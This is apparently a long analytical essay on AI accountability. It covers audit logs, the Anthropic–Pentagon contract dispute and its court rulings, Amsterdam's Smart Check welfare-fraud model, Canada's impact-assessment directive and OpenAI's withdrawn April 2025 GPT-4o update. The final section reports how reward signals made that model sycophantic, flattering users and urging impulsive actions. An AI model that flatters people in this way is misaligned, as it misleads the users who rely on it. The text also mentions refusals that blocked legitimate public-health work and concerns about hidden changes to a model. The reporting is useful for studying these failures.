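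Keeping better records of work can change the work itself. *Accountability Capture* (Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues, 2025) is named for the way organisations rearrange activities to make them recordable, and for the side effects. The paper reports a survey of 100 people who build, manage or use algorithmic systems. Of these, 58 said record-keeping had changed their organisation, and 50 of the 58 called the changes positive. Some reported that colleagues had become more careful.

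But 47% said their organisation used the records to monitor or improve staff performance, and 23 respondents said employees had tried to resist or evade record-keeping. One described colleagues altering large amounts of data to meet performance targets and changing it back after the audit. A tamper-evident log could expose the second change but would not stop anyone from entering the misleading figures. Other respondents described staff becoming depressed or less active. The survey relies on respondents' accounts of their workplaces, and most had no more than five years' experience, so its percentages are a rough guide to how common these effects are.

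Flock's logs show a similar conflict between scrutiny and privacy. Anyone who obtains an unredacted entry can see whose car the police were looking for. Removing the plates protects those people, but once officers' names are removed too, an outside reader cannot see that one officer repeatedly looked up the same car. Keeping a restricted copy for an independent auditor would be a better compromise than deleting the details from every outside agency's log.

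Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021) warn in *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* that too much information, or the wrong kind, can make a system harder to understand. They want records to fit the needs of the people who will examine them.

### What logs do well

Logs can deter people who expect someone to check them, and the survey provides modest evidence of this in the staff who were more careful. Logs evidently did not deter the officers who typed "immigration" into Flock's software, perhaps because they believed the searches were allowed.

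The case for logs is stronger when someone challenges a decision. Without a record of the data a system used, a reviewer may be unable to tell a mistake from a correct refusal. Cobbe and colleagues also propose recording how an organisation commissioned, tested and used the system, so that a reviewer can trace a wrong decision to a fault in the wider process. Otherwise, a successful appeal may correct one case without fixing the cause.

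Good records also protect people and systems from false blame. In Zhao and colleagues' invented case, separate entries from the agent, the approval server and the mail gateway agree about one email, which clears the agent of breaking the firm's policy on that occasion. *Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026) presents a system that signs every message between agents and assigns responsibility using only messages it can verify. Du and Chen prove that Audita will never find a rule-following agent culpable, even when other agents conspire to make that agent one cause of an accident. The proof assumes that nobody steals a signing key, that the agents influence each other only through the recorded messages, and that investigators can rerun the system exactly. In test incidents modelled on public records of robot accidents, Audita blamed nobody when no one was at fault, whereas AI judges always named a culprit.

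Audita reports four findings separately, following the law of negligence: what duty someone had, whether they breached it, whether the breach affected the outcome, and what harm resulted. Suppose a police log accurately records who searched for a car, when, and that the search was for ICE. In Illinois, that entry could be evidence of a breach, because state law restricts the use of the data. In a state with no such restriction, the same entry could help show that the search led to someone's deportation, but an auditor would have no breach to report.

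## The dispute over "any lawful use" of AI by the US military

A supplier can prohibit by contract uses of AI that no law restricts. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, supplied them to the US military on the condition that they not be used for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. In early 2026 the Department of Defense, which the administration calls the Department of War, insisted that Anthropic drop both restrictions. The company refused, and the government moved to bar it from federal work. Two courts have since issued opposing rulings on two versions of the ban.

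### From a contract clause to a ban

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the department signed an agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's usage policy for military work was looser than its policy for ordinary customers. For instance, it permitted offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but it always contained the two prohibitions, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

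In autumn 2025, during talks about putting Claude on a new military platform, the Defense Department told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" of the model. On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to include "any lawful use" language in every AI services contract. Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the department's negotiator, Emil Michael, that Claude's training and testing gave the company no confidence that the model was safe for either of the uses those restrictions covered. He also repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

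Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He called Claude's capabilities "exquisite" and Anthropic's concerns "understandable", then gave the company three days to accept his terms. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from government work, or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Judge Rita Lin, who heard the California case, later pointed out that these threats contradict each other, because the Act would apply to a company essential to national security.

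Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. He signed the formal designation on 3 March. On 4 March Michael sent Amodei new contract language with the message "I think we are very close here."

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break. In a leaked memo, Amodei told his staff that the "safety layer" in that agreement was "safety theater". The agreement as first announced did not explicitly bar the government from buying detailed records about Americans, according to Axios' *AI's mass surveillance problem*. OpenAI later changed its terms.

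### Two statutes, two rulings

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws. One, section 3252, dates from 2010 and covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or "maliciously introduce unwanted function" into a national security system. Lin suspended that designation in March and set it aside on 27 August. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for publicly criticising it, and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. She also held that a supplier who openly insists on contract terms is not a saboteur. Her ruling left the department free to stop buying Claude.

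The other law is the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, and challenges under it go directly to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. In April that court refused to suspend the designation. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with military procurement during an armed conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

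On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation by two votes to one. The 2018 law covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product so as to "deny" its function, and the majority held that the person's motive is irrelevant. The test "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", the judges wrote, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). They had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower statute. On free speech, the two courts disagree about why the government acted. Lin found that it acted because of Anthropic's public statements, whereas the D.C. Circuit majority found that it acted because the company refused a contract term.

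Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, concluding that "manipulate" should mean deliberate, deceptive acts because it appears in the statute alongside verbs such as "sabotage". On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The request was still pending in November. Morse thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). For now, the designation under the 2018 law stands.

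Neither ruling settles how the military may use AI. The courts were deciding what the government may do to a supplier that says no.

### What surveillance the law permits

Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said in February that the department had "no interest" in using AI for mass surveillance of Americans, "which is illegal" (Fox News, *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*). But Wittes (2026) explains in *The Situation* that "mass surveillance" is not a category in American law, and that some of what people mean by it is legal. For example, the Pentagon can legally film everyone who approaches its doors and match their faces against pictures of known terrorists. Wittes, who edits the legal publication Lawfare, also knows of no law against filming road traffic from satellites or aircraft.

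Other kinds are plainly illegal, such as targeting Americans' communications in bulk without individual warrants. Congress has also authorised some large programmes with limits. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets agencies collect communications on a vast scale, but they may target only foreigners outside the United States.

The disagreement was about lawful surveillance. If Parnell was promising only to avoid illegal surveillance, his promise adds nothing to an "any lawful use" clause, which already excludes it.

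Purchased data is the main example. Amodei said in a public statement that the government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Axios adds that few rules limit what agencies may do with data that anyone can buy. Amodei was concerned that a capable model can combine scattered records, each of which may reveal little, into a full picture of a person's life, and can do so for everyone.

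Suppose an analyst needs one working day to combine a person's location history, browsing and purchases into a profile. Profiling a million people would then take 4,000 analysts a year of 250 working days, so an agency would reserve the work for people it had some reason to investigate. If a model could do it for a dollar a person, profiling all of them would cost $1 million. The law would treat each purchase of data as it did before, but cost would no longer deter the agency from profiling people it had no reason to investigate.

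Mistakes would increase with the number of profiles, and the people profiled would be unlikely to find out, because building a profile is not itself an adverse decision that the agency would have to announce.

### Could Anthropic enforce its limits?

Anthropic wrote the usage policy, and the companies that run military platforms agreed to it. The Americans whom the surveillance limit might protect were not parties to those contracts and had no say in the wording. Anthropic could relax the limit without asking them, as it had already done with other military restrictions.

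Anthropic also had almost no way of detecting a breach. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the company could not see the department's prompts. The government version of Claude includes a monitor that scores prompts for risk, but Anthropic has no access to the scores. Only the department that committed a breach, or its contractors, would therefore have records of it. The monitor cannot block anything, and Anthropic cannot alter a deployed model or shut it down.

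A supplier can still ask questions, but doing so carries risks. In January 2026 the military captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in a raid. Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* reports a senior official's claim that an Anthropic executive had asked Palantir, the software company through which the military was using Claude, whether the model was used in the raid. The official took the question as disapproval. Anthropic denied discussing particular operations with its partners beyond routine technical matters, and Amodei told the department that he had no objection to the use. Michael still cited the episode as one reason he considered the company a risk.

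Even if someone, perhaps a journalist or a whistleblower, proved a breach, Anthropic could not stop the use. It could protest, go to court over the contract or withhold its next model, but the department would still have a working copy of the current model and any profiles it had already built.

Training a model to refuse certain requests avoids the need for detection, but it can also block legitimate work. In 2025 the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, and Anthropic had to work with the government and other companies to fix the problem. Such refusals are also the Pentagon's greatest fear about a supplier.

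Competition weakens contract limits further. By February, OpenAI, Google and xAI had agreed to lift their usual guardrails for unclassified military work, and the senior official told Axios that one of them had accepted "all lawful purposes" in full. The official admitted that replacing Claude quickly would be difficult because the other companies were "just behind" in specialised government applications. The department gave itself 180 days to remove Claude. If rivals accept wider terms, one supplier's limit can delay a use only for about as long as it takes to replace that supplier.

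That delay may be expensive for the supplier. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. Henderson warned in her dissent that whoever replaces Anthropic will have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same designation. If the ruling survives, other developers will have a strong reason not to propose such limits.

### The government's case

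Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". Michael had raised the same objection when he called the company's limits "not democratic". The objection is strongest in war, when a supplier's mistaken judgement could lead to deaths.

The senior official also said it was often unclear whether a use would fall under Anthropic's prohibitions, and that the military could not negotiate each case. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders said at a meeting in December 2025 that the department would have to call them in real time to get an exception. Vivek Chilukuri of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, told Axios it was "completely reasonable" for the Pentagon to want full control within the law. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, said existing department policy on AI and autonomous weapons was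 adequate, and attributed the dispute largely to personalities and politics.

The government also argues that a supplier's influence over its model is itself a security risk. In a memo of 2 March, Michael warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of an operation. Anthropic produced detailed evidence that it could not, and the department's lawyers stopped defending the claim. They argued instead that a future version of Claude might contain hidden changes.

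The appeals court accepted a version of this argument. The majority reasoned that the military will need new models and that Anthropic shapes each one through training. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect of overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly", as quoted in Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Thayer's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026) had similarly criticised Lin's decision for giving too little weight to the uncertainty a military faces when a vendor "reserves control over lawful military uses".

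This concern is partly justified. Training does affect what a model refuses to do, and testing can miss behaviour that appears only in unusual conditions. But the department and its cloud providers test every new Claude model, and the department decides when to install it. Its lawyers also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Signing the clause would not have removed the danger either, since the lawyers said the department feared secret changes whatever its contractual rights. The concern supports careful testing of every supplier's models much more than it supports banning one supplier.

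The government argued that buying from another company instead would not be enough, because ending its own contracts would not remove Claude from its contractors' systems. The appeals court agreed that Hegseth could make a "clean break" rather than investigate every contractor's use of Claude. Lin was unconvinced, because ordinary procurement rules seem to provide ways to exclude a subcontractor and the department had not explained why they were inadequate.

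Conservatives have also criticized the designation. National Review's *No, the D.C. Circuit Did Not Give Trump a Victory over Anthropic* called it "plain old bullying" and noted that government employees kept using Claude after Lin's first ruling.

### Anthropic's case

Anthropic had a different reason for each limit. It objected to autonomous weapons because, Amodei says, today's models are not reliable enough to run them. He accepts that weapons which choose and attack targets without human involvement "may prove critical for our national defense", and he offered to work with the department on improving reliability.

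A developer is well placed to make that judgement because it has seen how its models fail. The objection would be easier to assess if the two sides agreed on a maximum error rate under realistic conditions. This would replace a general prohibition with a threshold that the department could test a model against before deployment.

Wittes doubts that the limit affects anything now, because the military does not use fully autonomous weapons. He also finds the limit unclear. For example, he asks whether Anthropic would object to Claude running a system that shoots down drones and missiles, since falling debris can kill people even though the targets are machines.

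Anthropic had a technical worry about surveillance, that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. But the company's main argument was that existing law was not written for what AI makes possible. Unlike an error rate, this is a judgement about how much power a government should have over its citizens, and a developer has no special authority to make it. Gantt's objection that unelected executives drew the lines is therefore stronger for surveillance than for weapons.

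Wittes supports Anthropic's lawsuit and its right to refuse business, and calls the government's conduct "a gross abuse". But he finds it unclear what the surveillance limit covers. Read literally, it might stop Claude from helping to guard a military base or study vaccination records. He would have it cover only the covert, bulk acquisition of data about Americans without a warrant or other legal process, whether or not the acquisition is legal. He would let the government analyse data it already lawfully holds.

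His definition is clearer and would cover more than communications, but it would leave out much of what worries Amodei. An agency may acquire location records one year and purchase histories the next, each for an ordinary reason, and the intrusion occurs when a model combines them.

### Limits set by Congress

Steve Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, told Axios that neither the Pentagon nor a company should be writing these rules, and called for updated ones. Chilukuri thinks the lack of clear rules helped cause the dispute. Congress has not yet set any, although Amodei says members of both parties there have opposed the purchase of Americans' data.

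A statute would answer the strongest objections to both sides. Elected representatives would make the decision, and the department could not avoid the limit by changing vendors. The statute would have to restrict how agencies combine and search data, as well as how they obtain it, to address Amodei's concern. Congress could also give inspectors with security clearances access to the records that Anthropic never saw.

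Inspectors would matter because officials can disregard a statute too. Section 3252 required Hegseth to tell congressional committees which less intrusive measures he had considered and why they would not work. He sent six identical letters that discussed no such measures, and the committees did not ask for more. Lin ruled that this broke the law, but she could rule only because Anthropic knew about the designation and could afford to sue. If an agency secretly combined purchased records about someone, that person would probably never know there was anything to challenge.

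## Amsterdam's welfare fraud model and tests before deployment

A deployer can limit its use of AI by deciding in advance what a system must achieve and dropping it if it fails. Amsterdam did this with Smart Check, a model that selected welfare applications for investigation. The city began designing it in 2019, tried it on real applicants in 2023 and abandoned it that November. The fullest account is the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a joint investigation by MIT Technology Review, the newsroom Lighthouse Reports and the Dutch newspaper Trouw. The city gave the reporters several versions of the model and data on its performance.

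### What the model was for

When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker checks the application for irregularities and can pass it to investigators, who may ask for bank records, summon the applicant or visit their home unannounced. The investigation may also delay payment. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, according to figures from Harry Bodaar, a welfare policy adviser to the city.

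Amsterdam intended Smart Check to take over the caseworker's first screening. The city wanted to investigate fewer people and find problems in a higher share of cases. It projected savings of €2.4 million a year and up to 125 fewer people facing debt collection. It also had good reason to be careful after an earlier scandal over a national algorithm for detecting childcare benefit fraud. The authorities had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or migrants' children, and the Dutch government resigned in 2021.

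The city chose an "explainable boosting machine", a type of model that lets staff see how each input affects a score. The model used 15 inputs, including an applicant's assets, past benefits and number of addresses on file. The designers left out gender, nationality and age, as well as postcodes, which can stand in for ethnicity. The model flagged any application that scored above 0.56.

The model learned from 3,400 past investigations, which were a poor sample of ordinary applications. More than half of the training cases were labelled "investigation worthy", but caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. The city also admitted that the labels depended on subjective judgement.

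### Choosing a definition of fairness

A false positive here is an application that the model flags although it doesn't need investigating. The city decided that the model would be fair if it wrongly flagged the same share of every group, so that needless investigations burdened every group equally.

The size and direction of the bias depend on how it is defined. Of every 1,000 applicants in each group, the original model flagged about 346 Dutch applicants, 137 of them wrongly, and about 530 non-Dutch applicants, 177 of them wrongly. On the city's measure, non-Dutch applicants were 29% more likely to be wrongly flagged. Among people whose applications were in order, the model flagged 44% of the non-Dutch and 26% of the Dutch, a rate 70% higher for the non-Dutch. Among flagged people, the bias was against Dutch applicants, because 40% of the flags on them were wrong, compared with 33% of those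 on non-Dutch applicants.

Unless a model never wrongly flags anyone, no adjustment can remove all of these gaps while the groups differ in how many applications need investigating. If a model flags 30% of each of two groups and is wrong about a third of the people it flags in each, it wrongly flags 10% of both groups, which meets the city's definition. But if half the first group and three quarters of the second had applications that needed no investigation, the chance of a wrongful flag for those applicants would be 20% in the first group (10 ÷ 50) and 13% in the second (10 ÷ 75).

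The city's choice was defensible because an unnecessary home visit is a burden regardless of the statistics for the rest of the group. But it also decided whose complaint counts, and an honest applicant might reasonably have preferred the second measure.

### Correcting the first version

In May 2022 the city's analysts ran the first version on applications from the previous year. Experts then re-examined the flagged applications, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

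The city also tested its caseworkers for bias, which deployers rarely do. The caseworkers showed the opposite bias, wrongly flagging women more often than men and Dutch nationals more often than others.

To correct the model, the analysts changed how much each past case counted in training. Among the cases worth investigating, they gave more weight to those of Western nationals and less to those of non-Western nationals. They did the reverse for the other cases. Nationality was not an input to the model, but the model could learn patterns in other inputs that correlated with it. The new weights weakened the link between those patterns and a high score.

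After this reweighting, the model wrongly flagged almost equal shares of Western and non-Western applicants. In internal tests, it was also 20% more accurate than caseworkers. However, Lighthouse found that the reweighting had widened the gap in how often flags were wrong and had made the model less fair to full-time parents. The analysts had tried to correct only the bias against migrants.

### Who approved it and who objected

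The city's data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte approved the project. The city listed Smart Check in a public register of government algorithms. It stated there that the model treated groups more equally than current practice on almost all sensitive characteristics, and that it could select applications for investigation better than staff could.

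The Participation Council, a 15-member committee of benefit recipients and their advocates, disagreed. City staff first presented the plan to the council in autumn 2021. In response to its criticism, they cut the number of inputs and excluded age, and Amsterdam University of Applied Sciences' *Slimme Check* (2024) credits the council with "valuable input". But in March 2022 the council still told the city to stop the experiment, arguing that scoring everybody was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

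Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, warned that equal results for migrants overall could hide unequal results for migrant women, or for migrant women in certain postcodes. The elected city council had no vote on the pilot. Its members learned of the project in March 2023, the month officials planned to start.

### The live pilot

A live pilot is a limited trial on real cases, and a stopping rule is a result, set in advance, that ends the trial. According to Lighthouse, the pilot ran from June to August 2023, and the model screened all of the nearly 1,600 incoming applications. This time, a flag could lead to an investigation with real consequences.

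The model met neither of the city's two criteria, which were that it be free of bias and that it select applications better than caseworkers. It flagged more people than caseworkers had, and its flags were hardly more likely to be right than theirs. It was 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch nationals than others. Both biases had reversed since the first version.

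The model probably flagged too many people because its cut-off of 0.56 was too low for ordinary applicants, given how many of the training cases had been worth investigating. Lighthouse thinks the city could easily have raised the cut-off. The reversed bias is harder to explain. Reweighting might account for the change between nationalities, but it had left the earlier bias against men in place.

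The published accounts disagree about whether caseworkers screened the same applications as the model. According to the Pulitzer Center, a person reviewed each application alongside the model. Lighthouse reports that the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening, so the city could no longer compare the two. If Lighthouse is right, the finding that Smart Check was no better than caseworkers depends on the caseworkers' record with earlier applicants, which is weaker evidence than having both assess the same applications.

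### How a model can pass one test and fail the next

Bias can appear without any change to the model. Suppose a hypothetical model flags everyone with more than two addresses on file. In the old applications, 50 in every 1,000 women and 50 in every 1,000 men had that many addresses for innocent reasons. Among the new applicants, a few more women have stayed with relatives after a separation, so the model wrongly flags women more often than men.

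| Applications | Wrongly flagged per 1,000 women | Wrongly flagged per 1,000 men | Women's rate ÷ men's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old data | 50 | 50 | 1.00 |
| New applicants | 61 | 50 | 1.22 |

The first test gave a correct result for the people in the old data, but it could not show how the same rule would affect people in different circumstances.

Chance can produce the same pattern. At the rates in the second row, a pilot with 800 women and 800 men would wrongly flag about 49 women and 40 men. A model that treated both sexes identically would produce a gap at least that large, in either direction, about a third of the time. The city would need about 6,800 people of each sex to have an 80% chance of detecting a real gap of this size at the usual standard of statistical significance, which would take roughly two years at the pilot's pace. A rule that stops a trial whenever the gap exceeds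 20% would therefore often end trials of fair models, but a longer trial would expose more people to the model if it were unfair.

Investigators decided which of Smart Check's flags were wrong, so the measured bias would also change if they became stricter or more lenient with one group, even if the same people applied.

### Why the city stopped

Paul de Koning, the consultant who managed the pilot, said the city could not "definitely" say the model was not discriminating. He and others wanted about 12 more months to test and refine it. Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, ended the pilot instead.

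The criteria helped because they required the city to prove that Smart Check was fair and better than its staff. A 22% gap in a pilot this small might have been partly chance, but the city had not shown that the model met either criterion. The team also knew from the start that it would have to cancel the project if it couldn't correct the bias. Neither account mentions a maximum acceptable gap, and if none was set, there was room to argue for another year.

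Testing the caseworkers also gave officials a benchmark for the model. Without it, they could have defended a biased model by assuming that caseworkers were more biased, or rejected any model with a measurable disparity by assuming that caseworkers were fair.

Groot Wassink still had to accept the result. He later told the city council that a pilot showing "enormous bias" would have been very difficult to justify, and that other parties would rightly have criticised him. Dutch voters had recently seen a government fall over a similar system, so he had more to lose by continuing than an employer in New York does by keeping a hiring tool with a poor audit. The city had also spent relatively little, an estimated €500,000 plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

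Screening remained unfair after Amsterdam stopped the model, because the work went back to caseworkers, whose bias against women and Dutch nationals the city had just measured. The city promised a report on human bias in the welfare process but has postponed it several times. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, pointed out that returning to the old process was also a decision. Jiahao Chen, an ethical-AI consultant, asked why people hold AI to a higher standard than human staff. One answer is that the city could switch off Smart Check in a day but can't do without caseworkers. That justifies stopping the model first, but not the delay in correcting the caseworkers' bias.

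### Objections to the purpose

More than a year before the pilot, the Participation Council had asked the city to stop, and a better pilot result would not have resolved its objection. De Zwart likewise questions whether a government may use data about past behaviour to judge what its citizens will do. He suggested building an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but haven't applied. Such a tool could use much of the same data and the same kind of model, and its errors would be less likely to get someone investigated.

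An accuracy test can show whether a model finds errors more efficiently, but not whether the city should score every applicant to find them. Amsterdam spent years on the technical questions before its elected council members could debate whether it should. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green member of the council, said questions such as what kind of profiling is justified belong to politics and can't be put "into a checkbox".

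Defenders of the model can reply that rejecting it doesn't end suspicion of welfare applicants, because caseworkers were already selecting people for investigation. A more accurate model would have spared some honest applicants a home visit. This is a good argument against anyone who accepts the existing checks, but it is weaker against Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member of the Participation Council, who said the council had always considered the existing system discriminatory as well.

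A right of appeal may not win over such critics either. In *Automatically disadvantaged?*, the Max Planck Society uses Smart Check as an example to describe a study in which a hypothetical right of appeal increased trust in AI only slightly and did not change benefit recipients' basic opposition.

### Canada's graduated threshold

Amsterdam designed its tests around one model, whereas Canada's federal government has a standard procedure for all the systems its departments use to make or support decisions about people's rights, privileges or interests. Its Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which took effect in 2019, requires a department to publish an Algorithmic Impact Assessment before a system goes into use. The directive covers decisions to launch an investigation into someone's conduct, according to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *4th review of the Directive on Automated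 Decision-Making* (2024). A federal version of Smart Check would therefore probably need an assessment. The EU's AI Act also requires some deployers to assess a system's impact, as did Colorado's original AI law.

The assessment is a questionnaire that the department fills in itself. The current version, described in the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, has 65 questions that measure risk, worth up to 169 points. Data (55 points) and impact on people (52) carry the most points, and the rest are for the project, the system, the algorithm and the type of decision. Another 41 questions, worth up to 77 points, cover measures that reduce risk, such as consultation, bias controls and privacy protection. If a department earns at least 80% of these mitigation points, it deducts 15% from its risk score. It then divides the result by 169 to find the system's impact level.

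Suppose a department builds a screening model and scores 14 points for the project, 9 for the system, 6 for the algorithm, 5 for the decision, 32 for impact and 30 for data. The total is 96, or 57% of 169, which puts the model in Level III. If the department also earns 62 of the 77 mitigation points (80.5%), its risk score falls to 96 × 0.85 = 81.6, or 48%, and the model drops to Level II. With 61 mitigation points (79.2%), the department gets no deduction and the model stays in Level III.

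That one point can have large consequences. The table combines the current score ranges with the main requirements in the 2023 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. The government amended the directive in June 2025.

| | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0–25% | 26–50% | 51–75% | 76–100% |
| Expert review | None | At least one expert | At least one expert | At least two experts |
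| Who makes the final decision | The system may | The system may | A person | A person |
| Explanation | General, published | General, published | Individual, with any refusal | Individual, with any refusal |
| Approval to operate | None | None | Head of the department | Treasury Board |

Under these rules, with the 62nd mitigation point, the department would not have had to explain each refusal to the person concerned or have a person make the final decision. Training requirements also rose with the level, from none at Level I to recurring courses at Level IV. In 2024 the Secretariat proposed that a senior official approve even Level I and II systems, and that people be notified of automation at every level. The Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government* confirms that the 2025 amendments strengthened testing, monitoring and senior officials' accountability. Existing systems had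 until 24 June 2026 to comply, according to *SCITUS* (2026), a paper proposing a compliance framework for Canadian organisations.

Amsterdam held consultations, tested for bias and reviewed privacy. These are the kinds of measures that earn mitigation points in the scoring, but bias still reappeared in the pilot. The instructions also tell departments to choose the lowest-scoring option when they don't know the answer to a question, so not knowing the answer to a risk question can lower a system's impact level.

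The directive requires departments to test for bias before launch and monitor results afterwards, but the 2023 text sets no maximum gap between groups, and no score rules a system out. The Treasury Board, a committee of ministers, can refuse to approve a Level IV system, whereas a Level II system could proceed without anyone's approval under the 2023 rules. Canada's procedure adds safeguards as the estimated risk rises, but it doesn't specify a result that would end a project. A department could add one by running a pilot like Amsterdam's and committing in advance to what would count as failure.

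### How well departments comply

Few departments published assessments in the directive's first years. The Logic's *Federal rules on AI too narrow and risk damaging public trust* reported that only two systems had gone through the process around 2022. By 2024, departments had published 18 assessments, according to The Conversation's *The federal government's proposed AI legislation misses the mark on protecting Canadians*.

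In November 2025 the government released its first register of federal AI systems. Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026), in *Bureaucratic Silences*, counted 409 systems at 42 departments and agencies. Comparing the 18 assessments with the 409 systems would exaggerate non-compliance, because the register is more recent and includes projects that departments are still exploring. Many of the systems also make no decisions about people. Das and colleagues found that 86% were for internal use, but not all of these are exempt, because the directive also covers scores that officials consult before deciding.

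Nobody can calculate a compliance rate without knowing how many systems needed an assessment. Researchers had the same difficulty with New York's missing bias audits. In *Canada's proposed AI Register*, the law scholar Teresa Scassa suggests that the register link to each system's assessment, or at least indicate whether one took place. Das and colleagues, who want more than links, found that the entries describe the technology but obscure the discretion, training and handling of uncertainty involved in using it. They call the result "visibility without contestability".

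The Secretariat made verifying compliance one of the aims of its 2024 review. It proposed that, before each system launches, a senior official approve and submit a summary of how it meets the directive, and that the Secretariat publish an annual overview. This would make it easier to hold someone responsible for a false statement. But a department that wrongly decides the directive doesn't cover its system wouldn't submit a summary, so the Secretariat would also need to check the systems that departments leave out.

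## The 2025 ChatGPT update and release thresholds at AI companies

Amsterdam tried its welfare model on nearly 1,600 applications before deciding whether to keep it. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model that then ran ChatGPT and was used by hundreds of millions of people. The update had passed the company's tests, but OpenAI withdrew it within days. The new version flattered users and also tended toward "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions", according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

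Researchers call this behaviour sycophancy. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes it as the single-minded pursuit of human approval, in which a model produces answers that look better to the people rating them without being better.

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, its staff could see that the model was misbehaving. Late that night they changed the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. No regulator ordered these changes, and California, where OpenAI is based, had no law on companion chatbots until that October.

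### How training produced the flattery

OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning. The model answers a prompt, reward signals rate the answer, and training makes highly rated kinds of answer more likely. The signals measure qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI's earlier account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback.

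Each change had looked beneficial to staff on its own, but the combination could still go wrong, as in this hypothetical example. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on user ratings, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. Three separate changes each move 10 percentage points of weight from the main signal to user ratings.

| Changes made | Weight on main signal | Weight on user ratings | Honest answer | Flattering answer |
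|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 10% | **0.77** | 0.63 |
| One | 80% | 20% | **0.74** | 0.66 |
| All three | 60% | 40% | 0.68 | **0.72** |

An engineer who tested any one of the changes alone would find that the honest answer still scored higher than the flattering one. When all three are combined, the flattering answer scores higher, and training pushes the model towards it.

### What the tests covered

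OpenAI tested the update on fixed sets of questions about mathematics, coding and chat, and the results generally looked good. It also ran an A/B test, in which it gave a small share of users the new version and compared their reactions with everyone else's, and the users with the new version seemed to like it.

The safety tests could block a launch, but they mostly covered harm a malicious user might do with the model's help. They also included questions about suicide and health. Tests for deception and hallucination (invented facts) mainly tracked progress and did not directly block launches.

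No test in the launch process measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document describing how its models should behave, explicitly discourages it. Staff had discussed the risk in GPT-4o for some time, and the company was already researching related problems such as emotional reliance on the chatbot.

Some expert testers who talked to the model before launch said it "felt" slightly off. OpenAI weighed that impression against favourable numbers and launched the update because the trial users had responded well. It later described this decision as "the wrong call".

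The decision to launch was less careless than it looks in hindsight. The testers were more worried about tone and style and had not identified sycophancy as the problem. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in under a year, which it could not have done if every vague misgiving had stopped a launch. But it could have taken another week to find out what the testers had noticed, without abandoning the update.

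### A rare harm among 500 million users

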